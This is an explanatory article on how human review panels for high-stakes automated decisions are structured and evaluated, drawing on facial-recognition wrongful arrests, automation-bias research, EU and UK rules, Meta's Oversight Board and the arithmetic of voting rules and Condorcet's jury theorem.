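# Review panels for high-stakes automated decisions: structure, membership and evidence

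## Automated decisions, single reviewers and panels

A review panel for automated decisions is a group of two or more people who examine, and can change, a decision that software has made or proposed about a person. Public bodies use such software to choose which families to investigate for child neglect, decide who qualifies for benefits and identify suspects from camera footage. Hospitals use it to read scans. In the simplest arrangement, one official or clinician checks each output. A panel assigns more people to that check, and they may vote separately or discuss the case together.

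The arrest of Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 shows what the check is for. Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, was working at his parents' home in Southampton when police handcuffed him on suspicion of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the arrest began with a face match. Thames Valley Police had searched for the burglar's face with software that the Home Office procured from Cognitec, a German company, and the software returned Choudhury's photograph. It runs some 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs. National police guidance treats a match as intelligence to follow up, so officers compared the two images and concluded that they showed the same man.

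Choudhury thought the man in the footage looked about eighteen, with lighter skin and no beard. He offered the arresting officers evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but they still held him in custody for nearly ten hours. When he asked his interviewers whether the suspect looked anything like him, they laughed, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. He did not learn that software had picked him out until a week later, after he complained. His solicitor, Gould (2026), argues his side in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, which adds that the custody photograph was more than four years old and that the officers seem to have registered little more than a broad ethnic likeness. The force denies that the arrest was unlawful and says that it rested on the officers' "own visual assessment".

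### Case review and system review

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or proposes to a human who may accept or reject it. In Choudhury's case, the software proposed a match, and the officers who compared the photographs were doing case review, the review of one decision about one person. In system review, reviewers consider whether an organisation should use the software, and how.

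Thames Valley Police conceded to Choudhury that bias in facial recognition technology may have led to his arrest. Research for the Home Office had found that at certain settings the software wrongly matched 4.0 per cent of Asian faces and 5.5 per cent of black faces, against 0.04 per cent of white ones. But an officer told him that there was no need to raise his case for wider learning, because facial recognition was "already subject to review at a strategic level". People reviewing the whole system can detect a hundredfold difference in error rates, which someone comparing two photographs can't. But they can't tell from error rates that Choudhury was in Southampton, so they lose some of their best evidence if nobody tells them about cases like his.

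In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child protection tool scores the likelihood that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and staff see the score when they decide which reports to investigate. A panel that reviews one family's case can find that the score misrepresents that family and set it aside. A system panel would consider whether the county should be scoring families at all. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, between "real-time" oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, and "systemic" oversight, such as a designer who watches a model's performance drift over many patients and retrains it.

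### Two ways for a review to fail

A reviewer can accept a wrong output or reverse a correct one. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the wrongful overturn rate is the share of its correct outputs that they reverse. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and its rate is one minus the catch rate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 100 are wrong and 900 correct.

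| Reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected | Catch rate | Correct outputs reversed | Wrongful overturn rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0 of 900 | 0% | 100 |
| Intervenes sparingly | 60 of 100 | 60% | 45 of 900 | 5% | 85 |
| Intervenes often | 80 of 100 | 80% | 180 of 900 | 20% | 200 |

The reviewer who intervenes often has the best catch rate in the table and leaves twice as many wrong decisions as no review at all. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one here, so review reduces the total only if the catch rate is more than nine times the wrongful overturn rate. The better the software, the harder that condition is to meet. (The total also counts every error as equally bad, which is rarely true: a night in a cell and an unsolved burglary are different harms.)

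A catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether review is worth having, and the rate at which reviewers agree with the machine is weaker still. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, cites an external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that officers followed VioGén's recommendation 95 per cent of the time. Those officers could have been perfect reviewers if VioGén was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, but if it was wrong in 20 per cent, they let through at least three quarters of its errors. To know how well they did, someone has to establish afterwards which outputs were wrong.

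### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for problems oneself. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, where a person fails to act on a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

A low catch rate doesn't by itself prove automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) separates automation bias from unaided error with a method taken from an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues. People judge first, then see the machine's answer, and the measure is how often they abandon a correct judgement for a wrong output.

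The evidence that the bias exists is fairly strong, and some of it concerns professionals. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. Police using live facial recognition in London judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the policing inspectorate has since found officers who treated the software's probability scores as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries. Habit may make the bias worse. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which people who had come to rely on a system were later less able to notice even its obvious errors.

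The size of automation bias among experts doing their own job is much less certain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. All four that found none used domain experts on work that resembled their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes the effect as varying with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

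### Green's case against human oversight

Laws on government software have mostly assumed that human reviewers are able to oversee it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress officials' discretion to override the software, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

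Green argues that all of these policies rest on abilities people have not shown. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody rubber-stamp them. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and most of the research he cites suggests they don't. Judges in several US jurisdictions have regularly overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Policies that require "meaningful" review call for reviewers who can disagree with the software, understand it and weigh other relevant factors. Judges can already disagree with it, as these overrides show. Explanations of an output sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

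In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a puzzle about automation. An agency adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. The problem is less serious when the reviewer has access to information that the software lacks. The officers in Choudhury's case needed to ask where he had been that day, which didn't require them to be better than Cognitec's software at comparing faces.

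Green also argues that if a human signs off every decision, the agency and the vendor can take credit for the software's successes and blame the person who signed for its failures. After police in Detroit wrongfully arrested a Black man on a false match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, said that facial recognition had not failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation". Thames Valley Police similarly cited its officers' visual assessment, but to defend the arrest they made rather than to condemn them.

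The evidence seems less one-sided than Green suggests. He says that the "vast majority" of it shows people cannot do the job, yet he also cites a study of the Allegheny tool in which experienced staff handling real reports overrode many of its errors. He accepts too that better design might help, for instance by making people commit to a preliminary judgement before they see the software's. So "cannot" looks too strong. His argument still supports the conclusion that an agency relying on human review to make its software safe should have to show that the review works.

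This is the core of Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and is trustworthy enough for the stakes. The agency would also have to produce evidence, from experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners, that the planned human oversight improves outcomes. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the proposal. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must report publicly on a surveillance technology and get the City Council's approval before using it. In the terms above, institutional oversight is system review. Green thinks case review cannot replace it, because even correcting every individual error would leave an unjust system running and make it harder to criticise.

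### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS shares much of Green's scepticism but spends more time on how to make review work. Its paper, which disclaims any legal interpretation, adopts four necessary conditions for effective review from research by Sterz and colleagues. The system must give the reviewer a means of intervening. The reviewer must have the information needed to evaluate the output, the authority to override it, and a genuine intention to protect the people the decision affects. The EDPS adds that organisations should give reviewers enough time and training, and choose reviewers with subject expertise where the decision demands it.

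These conditions can fail even when reviewers keep the formal right to override decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, and advisers could change the result. But the advisers had excessive workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients by matching income records, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took the view that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form an objective view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer needs the practical power to act on that view in the time available.

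Meeting the conditions makes good review possible without showing that it happens. The EDPS itself calls for standard measures of reviewers' performance.

### What panels are supposed to add

Some of these weaknesses come from relying on a single reviewer, and a panel might fix them, but a panel would have the others too. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, and adding members would not have given it that power. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among the people around a system than on one person's relationship with the machine. If this is right, how a panel works matters at least as much as its size.

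The most common hope for panels is that several people will catch more errors than one. The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the first. EU law already requires this for some biometric matches. The second person may see the first one's answer or work in parallel. In independent review, each reviewer records a judgement before seeing any other reviewer's. An aggregation rule then combines the judgements into one outcome. The rule may let a single objection stop the decision, or it may require a majority, unanimity or discussion to consensus. Some organisations add arbitration, a further review of cases that the first reviewers flagged or disagreed on. A pair or group often does this review.

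The effect of a second review also depends on which decisions it covers. Allegheny County has required supervisors to approve overrides of its tool. This check can prevent wrongful overrides, but it cannot catch a tool error that the first worker accepted, because the supervisor never sees it.

Extra people also don't help much if the same thing misleads all of them. In 2025 a face search in Jacksonville, Florida, returned Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away, as an 85 per cent match for a man selling a stolen car. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) identifies only one other investigative step, a photo line-up that police showed to the witness and his brother. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail. In a lawsuit over another false match from the same sheriff's office, the American Civil Liberties Union explains that a line-up is a poor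 check on a face search because an innocent person the software selects will resemble the culprit, so a witness is likely to pick him too.

A second hope is that panels will supply knowledge that the software and a single official both lack. A domain expert is a panel member chosen for professional knowledge of the matter being decided, such as a radiologist or social worker. A community representative is a member chosen because they belong to, or speak for, the people the decisions affect. The EDPS says that affected people often notice problems and other details of how a system works in practice that developers and auditors miss, but it is mostly discussing feedback forms and appeals, which give people much less power than a voting seat on a panel.

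Affected people might also accept a panel's decisions more readily. The EDPS expects trust to grow when organisations show people how their feedback changed a system. However, acceptance needs to be measured separately from error detection, because people may trust a panel that catches few errors. Green would count that trust as a harm because it would protect the software from the scrutiny it needs.

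## How rules and charters structure group review

Laws, charters and official guidance set out who should sit on a review panel and what the panel may do. They are evidence of a review's design, but not of how many errors it catches. For example, if a law requires two people to check every face match, both could still approve every match without checking it properly.

The Dutch tax service uses more than 100 tools to select taxpayers or returns for extra attention. It told the national data protection regulator that over three quarters of them involve human intervention. Nearly 15 per cent had none, and for a few it was unknown whether there was any. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, replied in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) that the service still had to establish whether this intervention was meaningful.

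### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act explicitly requires more than one reviewer for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person by matching their face or another bodily feature against a database, typically at a distance and without their taking part. Under Article 14(5), an organisation that uses such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check a claimed identity, such as passport gates.

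The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception depends on such a law being in place, but it covers the settings where a false match is most likely to lead to someone losing their liberty.

The duty does not apply until 2 December 2027. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed it along with the Act's other requirements for this class of high-risk system.

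The word "separately" in the article suggests independent review, but the article doesn't stop the second person from seeing the first one's answer. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the same recital, automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks. Both people start from the match that the software suggested. In Choudhury's case, more than one officer seems to have accepted the match, so requiring a second person's confirmation might not have spared him.

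### Data-protection law asks for a human, not several

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions only when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. The GDPR does not specify how many people must intervene. Colorado's law on facial recognition in public agencies requires "meaningful human review" but likewise does not require more than one reviewer.

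Since a token check does not count, much of the official guidance tries to explain what a real one involves. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), is unusually detailed. Both the draft and *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the final version that July, describe four themes: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The guidance gives organisations questions to work through, and the draft warns against treating it as a checklist.

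The draft mostly concerns a single "assessor", but it describes two situations that call for a "team-in-the-loop". Some decisions, for example in medicine, are too specialised for one person to master both the subject and the algorithm, so the person deciding the case works with a colleague who understands the software. In other processes, different people check the input data, the intermediate results and the final output. These teams divide the work, and nobody has to judge the same case a second time, so a mistake in a part that only one person checked can go unnoticed.

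The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) comes closer to describing a review panel. It applies the four-eyes principle, with independent reviewers, to decisions with legal effects or a high impact on individuals, such as disciplinary proceedings or the withdrawal of funds. Under the checklist, institutions should record how often reviewers agree and have a procedure for breaking ties. But the checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS says it is not a test of legal compliance.

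### A benefits tribunal and a platform's board

In the United Kingdom, someone refused a disability benefit can appeal to a tribunal that has used mixed panels for many years. For Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of long-term illness or disability, the panel ordinarily consists of a judge, a doctor and a member with experience of disability. The third member qualifies either by being disabled or by working with disabled people, paid or as a volunteer. The rules therefore allow the seat to go to a community representative or to someone closer to a domain expert, without distinguishing between them.

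The tribunal considers the evidence afresh and can replace the Department for Work and Pensions' decision with its own, even if that lowers the award. It usually reviews an official's judgement, informed by a health assessment, rather than a machine's output. It is a useful example of a fully developed panel structure, but its results might not carry over to cases where members review a software score.

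Meta's Oversight Board has reviewed machine decisions directly. The company, then called Facebook, created the Board to hear appeals about what it removes from its platforms or leaves up. In October 2020, a woman in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained several photographs of symptoms, some showing uncovered nipples, and a Portuguese heading that explained why she had posted it. An automated system removed the post, even though Facebook's policy allowed nudity for this purpose.

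After the Board selected the case, Facebook admitted the mistake and restored the picture, then argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board still heard the case and ruled in January 2021 that the removal had been wrong. It asked Facebook to get better at recognising text in images, to tell users when software had removed their posts, and to audit a representative sample of automated removals.

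Someone at Facebook, rather than the five experts, caught this error when the Board's choice of the case prompted the company to look. The Board also demanded that Facebook find out how many other posts it had removed in the same way, which extended the review from a single case to the wider system.

### Which cases reach the panel

Cases reach reviewers in different ways. Article 14(5) requires two people to check every match before anyone acts on it, while the EDPS would select decisions for review by how much is at stake. In breast screening, a case can go to arbitration when two readers disagree. The tribunal reviews a decision only after a claimant appeals. The Oversight Board receives far more appeals than it can hear and chooses cases that raise wider questions.

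Each trigger misses some errors. The AI Act's rule provides no second check for a match that the software missed. Arbitration triggered by disagreement cannot catch a mistake that both readers made. Appeals depend on people knowing that something went wrong and being able to act on it, which many can't. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a January 2024 workshop where officials, technology companies, academics and advocates discussed how people can challenge automated government decisions. It points out that people on low incomes often cannot afford a lawyer, free legal services are severely short of capacity, and an appeal can mean time away from work or caregiving. It recommends that agencies tell people when an automated process played a part in their case and explain what they would have to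 show to contest the result.

Even a perfectly accessible appeal system would mostly reveal errors that hurt the person concerned, because few people appeal against an overpayment. An organisation that wants to know its software's error rate therefore has to look at cases nobody complained about. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing randomly chosen people into the cases an algorithm has flagged, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone they review is suspect. The EDPS recommends auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10 per cent, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

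### How many members, and who appoints them

The groups are small. Article 14(5) requires two people, the benefit tribunal has three for a disability claim, and five members of the Oversight Board prepare each of its standard decisions. A group needs at least two people for disagreement to be possible and at least three for a majority to outvote a dissenter. None of these documents bases its number on evidence about how many people it takes to catch an error.

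How members are appointed probably matters more. An organisation that uses face recognition can pick both verifiers from its own staff, and they may share a manager, a training course and a queue of cases to clear. Tribunal members owe their posts to the judiciary, not to the department whose decisions they review. The Oversight Board falls between these two. Meta picked its first co-chairs and helped choose other early members, but trustees formally appoint members and the money comes through a trust. Its panels include at least one member from the region a case concerns. US rules address the same concern about independence by requiring research ethics committees to have at least one member with no other tie to the institution.

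Some guidance also covers what members should know. The EDPS wants institutions to write down the skills each reviewing role needs. Landau and colleagues recommend special training in the risks of automated systems for officials who decide appeals, including administrative law judges.

### Judging first, or seeing the machine's answer first

Reviewers who work independently of one another can still be influenced by the same software, for instance when two officials both start from the same red "high risk" label. Neither the EDPS checklist nor Article 14(5) requires reviewers to form a view before they see the software's output.

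The Dutch draft explains that the order might matter because people tend to hold on to the information they get first, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If a file opens with "potential fraudster", those words can influence how an assessor reads the rest of it. The regulator suggests that an organisation could test its own staff by having an assessor decide several cases before seeing the algorithm's output, then comparing the assessor's answers with the algorithm's. This also shows whether the assessor's own judgement ever makes a difference.

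Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) cite an experiment in which wrong advice did less damage when people received it after making their own judgement. In *Rethinking the Loop*, their report on software in US public benefits for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, they do not set a fixed rule but tell agencies to experiment with the order. That seems right, since the experiment tested people working alone, and judging every case before seeing the advice uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

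Another option is to give the human evidence that the algorithm doesn't use. In one of the Dutch regulator's examples, a delivery company's algorithm sorts customer complaints by the rating the customer gave, while a person considers whether the complaint is specific and serious. In another, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the assessor sees that he had a dentist's appointment. A second assessor who saw only the clocking-in times would probably have agreed with the algorithm.

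### Combining votes and overturning the decision

Under Article 14(5) both verifiers must confirm the match, so one objection is enough to stop any action based on it. That makes sense if wrongly acting against someone is worse than missing a true match. In a benefits office, if two officials must agree before refusing a claim, the claimant is paid when they disagree, whereas if they must agree before paying it, the claimant gets nothing. A rule for combining reviewers' decisions therefore needs to state what happens when they disagree.

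The tribunal decides by majority. Some other benefit appeals, about whether a person is fit for work, go to only a judge and a doctor, and the judge has the casting vote if they disagree. This avoids deadlock, but it means the judge's view prevails even on medical questions. Oversight Board panels seek consensus and decide by majority if they can't reach it, and a majority of the whole Board must then approve the decision. By contrast, doctors on the US boards that consider exceptions to liver-transplant priority scores vote separately.

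The EDPS recommends a route for escalating disagreements, if necessary to senior management, whether they are between reviewers or between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence in its answer. A reviewer can finish a case by accepting a confident output, but might have to defend a rejection to a superior. Having to defend rejections could prevent wrongful overturns, but it also gives a tired reviewer a reason to agree with the system.

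A panel's formal power to overturn an automated decision is no use if the panel has only the software's criteria to base its own decision on. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that US hearing officers, who are supposed to offer benefit claimants a fair appeal, often defer to the algorithm, sometimes because its criteria have displaced all others and left them little choice. Landau and colleagues argue that if the law promises care that is a "medical necessity", the factors in the software cannot be the only way to prove that necessity, and a claimant must be able to put other relevant facts to the reviewer.

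An agency may let front-line staff set a new level of home care, or only let them move the algorithm's figure up or down by a certain margin. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to document which of these they allow. According to the Dutch draft, workplace culture can also limit staff, because people who work in a strict hierarchy or expect harsh punishment for a mistake may not use their formal authority. For problems that go beyond one case, the EDPS recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which would let a reviewer halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

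### Reasons, time and feedback

The Oversight Board publishes its reasoning, including minority views. The benefit tribunal issues a short decision notice and writes a full statement of reasons if a party asks for one in time. The EDPS wants institutions to record and analyse every override, and to be able to trace every decision to its grounds. If reviewers must explain an override but can accept an output with a click, the difference in effort gives them a reason to accept. Asking for a one-sentence explanation of a random selection of acceptances would reduce this imbalance with little extra work.

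Rules seldom say how long a reviewer should spend on a case. The Oversight Board's standard timetable allows about 90 days, which is feasible only because it takes so few cases. The Dutch draft quotes research on social-media moderators who had only a few seconds to decide on each item an algorithm flagged. The regulator declines to set a minimum because the right time depends on the decision, but it asks organisations how many cases an assessor handles each day and whether managers set targets. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, with breaks after emotionally demanding decisions.

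Adding reviewers takes more staff time, and an agency that bought software to save money may not provide it. If the agency divides the same staff time among more people, each has less time to examine each case. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to account for the cost of oversight before they adopt a system. They also suggest that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favour whenever they can't review decisions promptly. An agency that had to pay claims it had not checked would have a strong reason to hire reviewers, although it would also pay some people who don't qualify.

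The last design choice is how far the panel's decisions bind the system's owner. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. It must respond publicly to the Board's wider recommendations but can reject them. The benefit tribunal can correct one claimant's award but cannot order the department to change how it assesses other claimants.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban illustrate this weakness with a hypothetical algorithm that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. Staff could raise the hours one person at a time, but someone with greater authority should fix the algorithm. They also think a sudden fall in overrides should prompt an investigation, since it might mean that the software has improved or that staff have stopped checking. Landau and colleagues treat a high rate of challenges as a possible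 sign of a flawed system. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because many people with good grounds never appeal.

To test more directly whether reviewers are paying attention, the EDPS recommends regularly planting simulated errors in their work and measuring how accurately and quickly they respond, provided that this harms nobody and doesn't disrupt their performance. An organisation that planted the same errors for single reviewers and for pairs could compare how often each caught them. If it also planted correct outputs, it could measure how often each wrongly overturned them.

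### A formal role for benefit recipients

The panels described so far mainly review individual cases. *Rethinking the Loop* says the people who receive benefits should also help decide whether an agency uses an algorithm at all, and should stay involved from the first discussion of the problem until the system is retired. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say oversight needs recipients and their advocates, the agency staff who use the software, and its developers. If software wrongly merges two people's records, for instance, a recipient knows at once which record isn't theirs.

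Their central demand is that recipients, or an oversight body they can join, hold formal powers, ideally including the power to approve or reject a use of AI. Failing that, the body should be able to obtain information from the agency and its contractors, who otherwise have little obligation to answer questions. Members would need technical help and enough time, because a standard 30-day comment period may be too short for a system that took years to build. They should also receive fair pay that doesn't count against their eligibility for benefits, since otherwise a recipient could lose income by serving.

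Landau and colleagues also call for involving or representing affected people at every stage, and for making a particular effort to include disabled people and those who speak little English. They wanted binding federal standards built on a 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

These proposals come from people with long experience of what goes wrong in benefits software, but neither group tested a recipients' panel. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that there is little research on how oversight should work in practice, and that a benefits agency can't use existing studies to choose a technique. They argue for including recipients partly to catch errors and partly because they think people subject to a system's decisions have a right to take part in overseeing it.

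### Laux's case for collective decisions

The legal scholar Johann Laux makes a more general argument for groups in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He starts from much the same evidence as Green, that human overseers are often unreliable because they lack competence or have bad incentives. His answer draws on democratic theory, in which safeguards such as limited terms and courts that can hear complaints protect against unwise or dishonest officials. Laux thinks the oversight of AI should build in distrust in the same way.

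Collective decisions are one of Laux's six principles, alongside others such as justification and transparency. When several people must agree on a decision, one person's incompetence or bad motive is less likely to determine it. Laux also separates oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects one already made. The tribunal is plainly corrective, while the two verifiers under Article 14(5) are closer to the first kind because nobody may act until they have confirmed the match.

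Laux's argument is a persuasive reason not to leave an important decision to one unsupervised official. It gives less support to the arrangements that organisations find easiest to adopt, such as adding a second reviewer who works for the same manager under the same targets. The two reviewers share the same incentives, so the second does little to institutionalise distrust. Much of the benefit Laux hopes for would have to come from appointing members separately and choosing people with something different to contribute, and the AI Act requires neither.

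### The arrangements compared

| Design choice | AI Act, Article 14(5) | EDPS checklist | UK disability-benefit tribunal | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the panel reviews | A machine's match | A machine's decision or recommendation | Usually an official's judgement | A platform's decision, by machine or moderator |
| What sends a case | Intention to act on a match | Legal effects or high impact | Claimant's appeal | Appeal or company referral, then selection by the Board |
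| Members | At least two | More than one | Judge, doctor, disability member | Five, with approval by a majority of the Board |
| Who appoints | Organisation using the system | The institution | Senior President of Tribunals | Trustees |
| Independent review first | "Separately", with no detail | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Own view before machine's output | Not required | Not required | Usually no machine output | Not required |
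| Aggregation rule | All required verifiers must confirm | Tie-breaker, then escalation | Majority | Consensus, otherwise majority |
| Power | Block action on the match | Override output, halt system | Replace the decision | Binding on the post, advisory on policy |
| Written reasons | Log entries may suffice | Record of overrides and grounds | Short notice, full reasons on request | Published decision |
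| Time per case | No minimum | Workload limit per shift | No fixed minimum | About 90 days as standard |
| Feedback to owner | No specific duty in this article | Analysis of overrides and failures | Decision in the individual case | Public recommendations that Meta must answer |

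## The mathematics of adding reviewers

A small calculation shows that whether a second or third reviewer helps depends at least as much on the rule for combining votes as on the number of reviewers.

### One example under several rules

In the earlier invented example, the software gets 100 of its 1,000 decisions wrong. The reviewer who intervened sparingly catches 60 per cent of those errors, leaving 40, but also reverses 5 per cent of the 900 correct decisions, adding 45 new errors. The total is 85 wrong decisions.

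Suppose a second reviewer with the same rates also checks every case. Assume for now that the two are independent, so that knowing whether one missed an error doesn't help you predict whether the other did.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 automated decisions are wrong, and two reviewers each independently catch 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overturn 5 per cent of correct decisions. If either reviewer can overturn a decision, an error survives only when both miss it. This has a chance of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the pair catches 84 errors. But a correct decision survives only when both leave it alone, which has a chance of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so they wrongly overturn about 88. If both must agree to overturn a decision, they catch only 36 errors (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) but wrongly overturn only about 2 correct decisions (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025).

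If each reviewer independently has a 0.6 chance of spotting an error, a panel of three that decides by majority has a 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648 chance of catching it, because at least two reviewers must spot it. If each reviewer also has a 0.05 chance of wrongly voting to overturn a correct decision, the same formula gives the panel a 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725 chance of overturning it.

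| Rule | Errors caught (of 100) | Correct decisions overturned (of 900) | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| Two, either can overturn | 84 | 88 | 104 |
| Two, both must agree | 36 | 2 | 66 |
| Three, majority | 65 | 6.5 | 42 |
| Five, majority | 68 | 1 | 33 |

When either of two reviewers can overturn a decision, they catch more errors than any other arrangement in the table but leave more wrong decisions than no review at all. Compared with one reviewer, they catch 24 more errors and overturn 43 more correct decisions. If both must agree to overturn, they catch 24 fewer errors than one reviewer and overturn 43 fewer correct decisions. The aggregation rule therefore trades missed errors against wrongful overturns. Letting either reviewer overturn is better than using one reviewer only if a missed error does at least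 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongful overturn. If the two are equally harmful, it is better only when the software is wrong in more than about 165 of the 1,000 decisions.

A majority of three corrects more errors than one reviewer and makes fewer wrongful overturns, with most of the benefit coming from the reduction in wrongful overturns. The third reviewer has to see only the cases on which the first two disagree, 48 wrong outputs and about 86 correct ones, so the panel needs roughly 2,134 readings instead of 3,000. This kind of arbitration, which breast-screening programmes use, does not correct the 16 errors that both of the first two reviewers missed.

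*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority voting minimises the total number of errors among equally accurate, independent voters, provided that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Software that is right nine times in ten doesn't meet that condition. When the two reviewers in the example disagree, the output is wrong in only 48 of about 134 cases, or 36 per cent, because there are so many correct outputs for a reviewer to object to by mistake. Letting the output stand may be reasonable for a small payment, but a 36 per cent chance of error looks much too high for an arrest.

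*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure that works like the both-must-agree rule. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides. The AI is therefore overruled only when two people who have not seen its answer both reach the opposite one. The researchers simulated this by recombining individual judgements from ten datasets on topics such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrest. They compared the results with those of people who saw the AI's advice and then decided alone.

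The two-person procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than one person with advice. It was about 10 points more accurate when the machine was right, which was 77 per cent of the time, but about 12 points less accurate when the machine was wrong. These results show the trade-off from the table in real judgements, though the experiment also changed whether people saw the advice, so the difference can't be due to the rule alone. An organisation that adds reviewers mainly to catch the machine's mistakes could adopt this procedure and catch fewer of them, even as its overall accuracy rises.

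### Condorcet's theorem and its reverse

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for large panels in 1785. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member must have the same probability of being right, which must be above one half, and whether one member is right must be independent of whether the others are. Under those conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

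The table illustrates the theorem. Panels of one, three and five reviewers, deciding by majority, catch 60, 65 and 68 errors. The improvement is slow because each reviewer's 60 per cent chance of catching an error isn't far above half. Wrongful overturns fall faster, from 45 to 6.5 to 1, because each reviewer is right about correct outputs 95 per cent of the time.

The theorem also implies that if members are wrong more often than not, adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) make the same point in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* about people who ask several AI systems the same question. If each reviewer in the example catches only 40 per cent of the software's errors, a majority vote of three catches 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35 per cent of them, and a majority vote of five catches 32 per cent.

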